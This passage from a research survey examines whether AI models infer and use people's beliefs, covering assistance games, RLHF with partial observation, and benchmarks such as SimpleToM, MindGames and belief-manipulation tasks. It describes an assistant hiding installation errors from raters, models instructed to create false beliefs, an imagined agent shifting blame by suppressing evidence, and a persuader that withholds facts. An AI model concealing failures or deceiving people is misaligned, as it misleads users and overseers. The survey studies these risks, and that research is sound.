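Later systems can handle far more goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan instead of listing every goal. When someone broke a block at the top of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other blocks at the top.

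People rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The imitator learned from only about nine recorded sessions of the expert's help, so comparing against it may overstate the advantage of assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game that approach at least 63% of the best achievable reward, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

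Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, make the inference faster by training a small language model to do it in one step. The model watches someone act and lists possible mental states, m₁, m₂ and so on, with a probability qᵢ for each. Its reward is

Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

For a given list, this is highest when the probabilities are those given by Bayes' rule. The training examples therefore don't need labels for what people really wanted. MindZero was more accurate than slower hybrid systems on both puzzles and household tasks. However, a planner or another language model has to estimate how likely the actions are. If those estimates assume that users know where the tea is, MindZero will learn to assume it too.

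*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tests false beliefs directly. Its simulated robot should help only when a false belief or an unstated goal is hindering someone. For example, if a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot should bring it to him from the fridge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 3.8% of the tasks, partly because it rarely acted. A system that records where each object is and where each person thinks it is completed 14.4%, but it completed none without this record. Part of its advantage over GPT-5.4 may come from rules that the researchers had extracted from earlier runs.

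### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

False beliefs can also distort reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human raters' preferences. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when raters see only part of what the model did. In their main example, an assistant tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation.

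Suppose the evaluator rates a visible failure at −5, a hidden one at −6 and no attempt at 0. If they think there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they will rate an empty log at −0.6 on average. Standard training applies this rating to what the assistant actually did, so it favors hiding failures over showing them, although the evaluator considers hiding them worse. The incentive disappears only if the evaluator thinks that at least five in six empty logs hide a failure.

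Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an assistant does worse work to make a good impression, for instance by printing long, unwanted logs to show that an installation succeeded. They prove that, if the same events always look the same to the evaluators, then whenever the behaviour that looks best to them is not actually the best, that behaviour has at least one of these faults.

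As a remedy, the training process should do much as the second kitchen assistant did and treat feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the feedback contained too little information. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings could not show how much the evaluator minded the suppression. The simulations also supplied the evaluator's exact beliefs, which real developers would not know.

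Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more realistic version, in which evaluators have beliefs about a few important features of what happened. In an early RLHF experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that knew what they believed could have learned that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate such beliefs but have not tested the idea.

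### Wrong models of human error

All these methods depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes, and behaviour alone cannot always show whether the assumptions are right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both what people want and how they choose. In the softmax choice rule, for example, reversing the sign of β and of every Q leaves β · Q unchanged, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish somebody who wants tea and usually chooses well from somebody who hates tea and usually chooses badly. We dismiss the second explanation as absurd, but somebody who often eats doughnuts could plausibly either want to eat them or be failing to resist them, and an assistant should respond differently in each case.

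Models can also omit things that people care about, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, or overestimate how competent people are. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, simulated builders trained only to finish the house had completed about 80% of it after three minutes, while real people had completed 25%. The researchers got better predictions by combining planning with imitation of recorded players.

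An assistant must also make an uncertain assumption about whether people act with it in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. For shape A, the person's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot initially gives shape A a probability of 0.25. If the person puts a block at the side, a robot that assumes they are acting alone raises this to only 0.4, so it finishes shape B. No move by the person could have made it build shape A. The paper's robot instead reasons that anyone who wanted shape B would have put the block on top to make this clear, so it finishes shape A.

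This makes the robot easier to correct, but only if the person knows how it will interpret their actions. Someone who wanted shape B and wasn't trying to communicate would put the block at the side half the time, and the robot would then build the wrong shape. If the initial probabilities were accurate and nobody tried to communicate, this robot would be wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the first robot.

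### Unsettled preferences and permission

Assistance games usually treat the person's goal as fixed, but people change their minds and may have no settled preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that assistants should allow for options that a person cannot rank. For instance, someone may be unable to say whether they prefer a better-paid job or more time with their family. An assistant that assumes the person can rank the two may mistake a hesitant choice for a weak preference.

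An assistant that knows exactly what someone believes and wants may still not know how to help them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe it is harmless. In the kitchen, the user's false belief affects only where they look for the tea, so an assistant can correct it and still give them what they want. But the smoker's false belief is the reason they want to smoke. BToM could infer the smoker's belief and desire correctly, but that would not determine whether an assistant should serve the desire they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

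An assistant may also infer an answer when it should ask. In an assistance game, a question is useful only for the information it provides, so an assistant that can predict the answer has no reason to ask. But people may want to be asked before an assistant spends their money, even if they would certainly say yes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts the objection this way: "A mandate is not only an inferred preference." Designers could penalize acting without permission, but the assistant would then have to infer how much each person minds, and it might get this wrong too. A fixed rule that certain actions require consent would avoid that inference, but it would lead to some unnecessary questions.

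## Whether language models use what they infer about people

A language model can correctly identify what somebody believes and then fail to use that belief when it predicts that person's behavior, judges them or helps them. Most of the tests described so far would not detect this, because they end once the model has answered a question about the belief. Users rarely ask an assistant to tell them what they believe, but the help they need often depends on it.

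### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this failure with 1,147 two-sentence stories, which language models wrote and people checked. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

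| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always identified the character as unaware of the problem, but in over a third of the stories it predicted what somebody who knew about it would do. The TrueBelief model from the food-truck study makes the same mistake by design. When asked to judge the characters' actions, GPT-4o called about 85% of them unreasonable, although the characters had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

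The contrast between the columns may be partly an artefact, because the main character is unaware in every story and there are no true-belief controls. A model that always answered "no" to the knowledge question would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 92% on it. A bias toward "no" would also lower the judgment scores, since the right answer there is always that the action was reasonable. It would not explain the wrong predictions, because there the model chooses between two actions.

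Telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference, but asking it to think step by step raised the accuracy of its predictions to 63% and of its judgments to 39%. In one story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned about how dangerous the snake was but assumed that her neighbour would know or suspect it was there.

Showing the model its own earlier answer about what the character knew helped most. It raised the accuracy of action predictions to 83% for GPT-4o and 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy on judgments rose to 84% for Claude but only 42% for GPT-4o. These models could usually predict an action when the prompt included the character's belief, but they often failed to take the belief into account without a reminder. A developer could add such reminders automatically, but only by knowing in advance which character's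 knowledge of which fact will matter.

Scores have not risen steadily with newer models. GPT-5, the most recent model in the comparison, did worse than both o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. Raising the reasoning effort of o1, the successor to o1-preview, changed its scores by only about a point.

### When the user is mistaken

Users sometimes tell an assistant what they believe. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether 24 language models would accept such a statement as a report of the user's belief. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that they built 13,000 questions from 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half altered to be false. In one type of question, the user says "I believe that", followed by one of the sentences, and then asks whether they believe it, and the correct answer is always yes.

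GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering. In an interview for Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who says they believe that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what fraction the user believes people use, ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

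The newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, correctly confirmed that "James" or "Mary" held a false belief 95% of the time, but did so for the user only 62.6% of the time. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false, and newer ones 34.3% less likely. For third parties' beliefs, the reduction was 15.5% in older models and 1.6% in newer ones. Newer models can therefore usually recognize that someone holds a false belief, but they often fail to when that person is the user, which is the most common case for an assistant.

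Part of the difference may arise because the question is odd. People seldom ask whether they believe what they have just said, so a listener might reasonably take it as a request to check the claim. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You*, found evidence that the models take it this way. They gave the same kind of question to ten open models, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were right about false beliefs 25% of the time when their written reasoning checked the facts and 76% of the time when it didn't.

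Nguyen and Salim tested whether fact-checking causes the errors by adding an instruction that required, allowed or forbade it. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false beliefs was 48% without an instruction, 37% when the models had to check the facts and 81% when they were not allowed to. Much of the problem therefore comes from models misunderstanding the task, which an instruction can largely fix. But a model can score perfectly on this test by repeating the user's sentence, so the improvement doesn't show that it will remember the belief later or use it.

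The user's wording also affected accuracy. Models were 50 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones when the user "vaguely remembered" them, but 14 points more accurate when the user "seriously doubted" them. The five largest models acknowledged false beliefs fairly reliably when users said they were up to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when users said they were 100% confident.

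Correcting users is usually good, but an assistant can do it better if it keeps track of what they think. Zou gives the example of a tutor, who has to recognise a student's confusion to clear it up. A pupil who thinks that multiplying always makes a number bigger will say that 8 × 0.5 is more than 8. If the tutor only gives the right answer, the pupil will still hold that belief and make more mistakes because of it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that a system first register the belief and then, if appropriate, check it. Forbidding fact-checking would be a poor remedy because, as Nguyen and Salim warn, it could stop a model from correcting misinformation.

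### Finding out what somebody wants

In these tests, the prompt contains everything the model needs, but an assistant often has to ask for information, as assistance games imply. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for instance about AI policy, each of which may raise or lower safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target is a computer program that knows only five of the effects and chooses whichever proposal looks best by its own values.

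The persuader can't lie but can choose which facts to reveal. In a simplified example, the target likes all three things equally, so a proposal scores 1 for each one it raises and −1 for each one it lowers.

| What the persuader has revealed | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed, and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | **A** |
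| Also that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader fails by revealing nothing or by revealing everything. To win reliably, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal only the two facts that favour A. In one condition the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values from the start, while in the other the persuader has to ask, and the target answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The table gives the success rates for 124 people, o1-preview and the later o3, which Moore and colleagues tested in a follow-up. Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time.

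| Persuader | Has to ask | Can see the target's knowledge and values |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The models were much better than people at choosing which facts to reveal when they could see what the target knew and valued, but worse when they had to find this out. They seldom asked questions. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with people's 0.5. It won 60% of games after seeing an example of a successful one, and 80% when each turn offered an explicit choice between asking and revealing. Each win rate comes from only 20 games, but the results suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once prompted to ask.

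The human scores are harder to interpret. People did no better when they were shown the target's mental states, even though this gave them all the information they needed. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully understand the instructions. The game also requires keeping track of up to 17 pieces of information, so it tests memory and planning along with theory of mind.

### Persuading people instead of a program

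The program responds only to relevant facts. The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), replaced the program with people who played the target's role and earned a bonus for choosing well according to the target's values. When the persuader had to discover those values, o3 now succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. In another experiment, where targets acted on their own values, o3 again did better than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when the persuader could see the target's views in advance.

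Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people by other means, such as rhetoric, without working out what they think. This is plausible, but people may also have mentioned what they liked without being asked. The program never did that, and o3 had done well against it when o3 had the information. In that case o3 would still have been using the target's values, and would only have failed to ask about them. The sample was also small, with fewer than 50 games for each kind of persuader in the condition that required asking, after Moore and colleagues excluded targets whose initial choice did not fit their assigned values.

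### A game of hints

Models also have to judge what others know in the board game Decrypto, which *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts for them. Two partners, Alice and Bob, share four secret words, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice gives three hints so that Bob can work out a three-digit code. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Their opponent, Eve, doesn't know the words, but she hears the hints and sees the codes from earlier turns. If "lightning" and "Zeus" both meant 3, she can guess that the third word has to do with storms. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand but Eve won't.

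The language models played worse than people and worse than simple programs that choose hints by how closely words are related. The programs had an advantage because partners with the same word associations hardly need to predict how the other will interpret a hint.

Lupu and colleagues also built versions of classic psychology experiments into the game. In their unexpected-contents task, Eve guesses the secret words, learns the real ones, and then says what she first thought or what another interceptor would think. In a perspective-taking test, Alice predicts what Eve will guess from her hints. If Alice expects Eve to work out the code, she should have given different hints, so this test can reveal a model that makes an inference but doesn't act on it.

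Recent reasoning models did significantly worse on these tests than older models. Some of the scoring is debatable, because a strict version of the false-belief question counts an answer as right only if the guess attributed to the other interceptor matches Eve's earlier guess, and two people with the same clues could easily guess different words.

### Making somebody believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) asks models to produce specified beliefs in simulated characters without conversation, by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Olivia believe the laptop is in the break room when it is really at reception, for example, a model can take her and the laptop to the break room and send her to the cafeteria. Like Anne in the Sally-Anne story, it can then move the laptop to reception while she is away.

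The 600 tasks were based on the kinds of action and belief in ExploreToM. Some required up to three such goals at once, or a belief about somebody else's belief. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the models questions about it. The table gives the approximate percentage of tasks that each model and a group of 40 people completed. The last column shows how often the models answered every question about a false-belief story correctly.

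| | True-belief goals achieved | False-belief goals achieved | False-belief questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% | |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0% | 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but achieved only a third of the false-belief goals. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the questions but achieved far more of the goals, and it often succeeded at a task after getting the matching questions wrong. Among these models, scores on questions about beliefs poorly predict which models can act on those beliefs. GPT-5's result also shows that the gap between answering and acting is not permanent in language models.

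GPT-5 was the only model to beat people on false-belief goals. The comparison is imperfect because people had to pass two simple tasks to take part, and they used a drag-and-drop display, which was adopted after pilot participants did poorly with a text version. People's success varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which may mean they relied more on a general method.

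Every model Slater and colleagues tested did better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which they call a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But true beliefs are easier to produce for a reason unrelated to honesty, since a model can usually produce them by letting everybody watch, while a false belief requires keeping somebody from seeing something. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, achieved as many true-belief goals as GPT-5 but almost no false-belief goals. GPT-5 did only about 8 percentage points better on true beliefs than on false ones, compared with 34 for people. If better models can deceive almost as easily as they inform, the gap will stop being reassuring.

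### Correcting and misleading

An assistant that corrects a user's mistake and a system that exploits it need the same information. In the kitchen example, an assistant that knows the user is wrong about the tea can tell them about the swap. A system designed to sell more coffee could use the same inference to decide to keep quiet. In an assistance game, the inference is helpful because the machine receives the person's reward. If a designer replaces that reward with the seller's profit, a more accurate model of the user makes the system better at serving the seller.

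MindGames illustrates this without any lying. The target would reject proposal A if it knew all the facts, so the persuader can win only by leaving it partly ignorant. Improving at the game therefore means getting better at choosing which facts to withhold. Slater and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has done something wrong and shifts suspicion to another agent by making evidence against that agent easy to find and suppressing evidence that would clear it. Better mind-reading would help the first agent do this, so a high score on any of these tests is not by itself evidence that a system is aligned.

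Designers also can't solve the problem by preventing systems from modelling minds. Gu and colleagues point out that a model with poor social reasoning might unknowingly help a user who means harm. If Moore and colleagues are right about o3, a system can also influence people effectively without modelling what they think. Not every false belief is harmful, either. Slater and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent avoids releasing documents that would reveal an unannounced product. They told the models in their experiment which beliefs to produce, so it measures whether a model can deceive when instructed. It doesn't show when a model would choose to deceive, or address whether it should leave someone mistaken, which depends on goals and permission.

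Modeling users carries risks even when it is meant to help them. Zou warns that a system that does this may rely on stereotypes and misjudge what its users need.

### Whether assistants need a model of the user

Someone could accept these results and still doubt that they matter much in practice. People already use language models for tutoring, advice and work, and they can say what they want and object when they don't get it. A user who is told that the 10% figure is a myth has probably received the most useful answer. Human targets listened to o3 even though it had failed the controlled game, which illustrates how different real conversation is from that game. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the inspection game that Sohail and colleagues used, without being given an explicit model of its opponent. On this view, an ordinary language model that keeps improving will serve users well enough,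 and a separate record of their beliefs would add complexity for little benefit.

User satisfaction is weak evidence for this view, because people who don't know they are mistaken can't complain that the assistant failed to notice, just as Lang and colleagues' evaluators couldn't penalise an error message they never saw. In a better experiment, some people would start their task with a false belief that affects what they ask for, and the assistant wouldn't be told. Researchers would then measure whether those people got what they wanted, rather than whether they liked the answer.

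Such an experiment should compare a current model working alone with the same model plus an explicit record of what the user seems to believe. If both helped mistaken users equally well, the record would be unnecessary. MindHelper failed without its record of people's beliefs, but it was designed to depend on that record, so its failure doesn't show whether a current model needs one. The experiment should also include users who are right, because an assistant that had merely learned to suspect every user of being mistaken would help those who were and annoy the rest.
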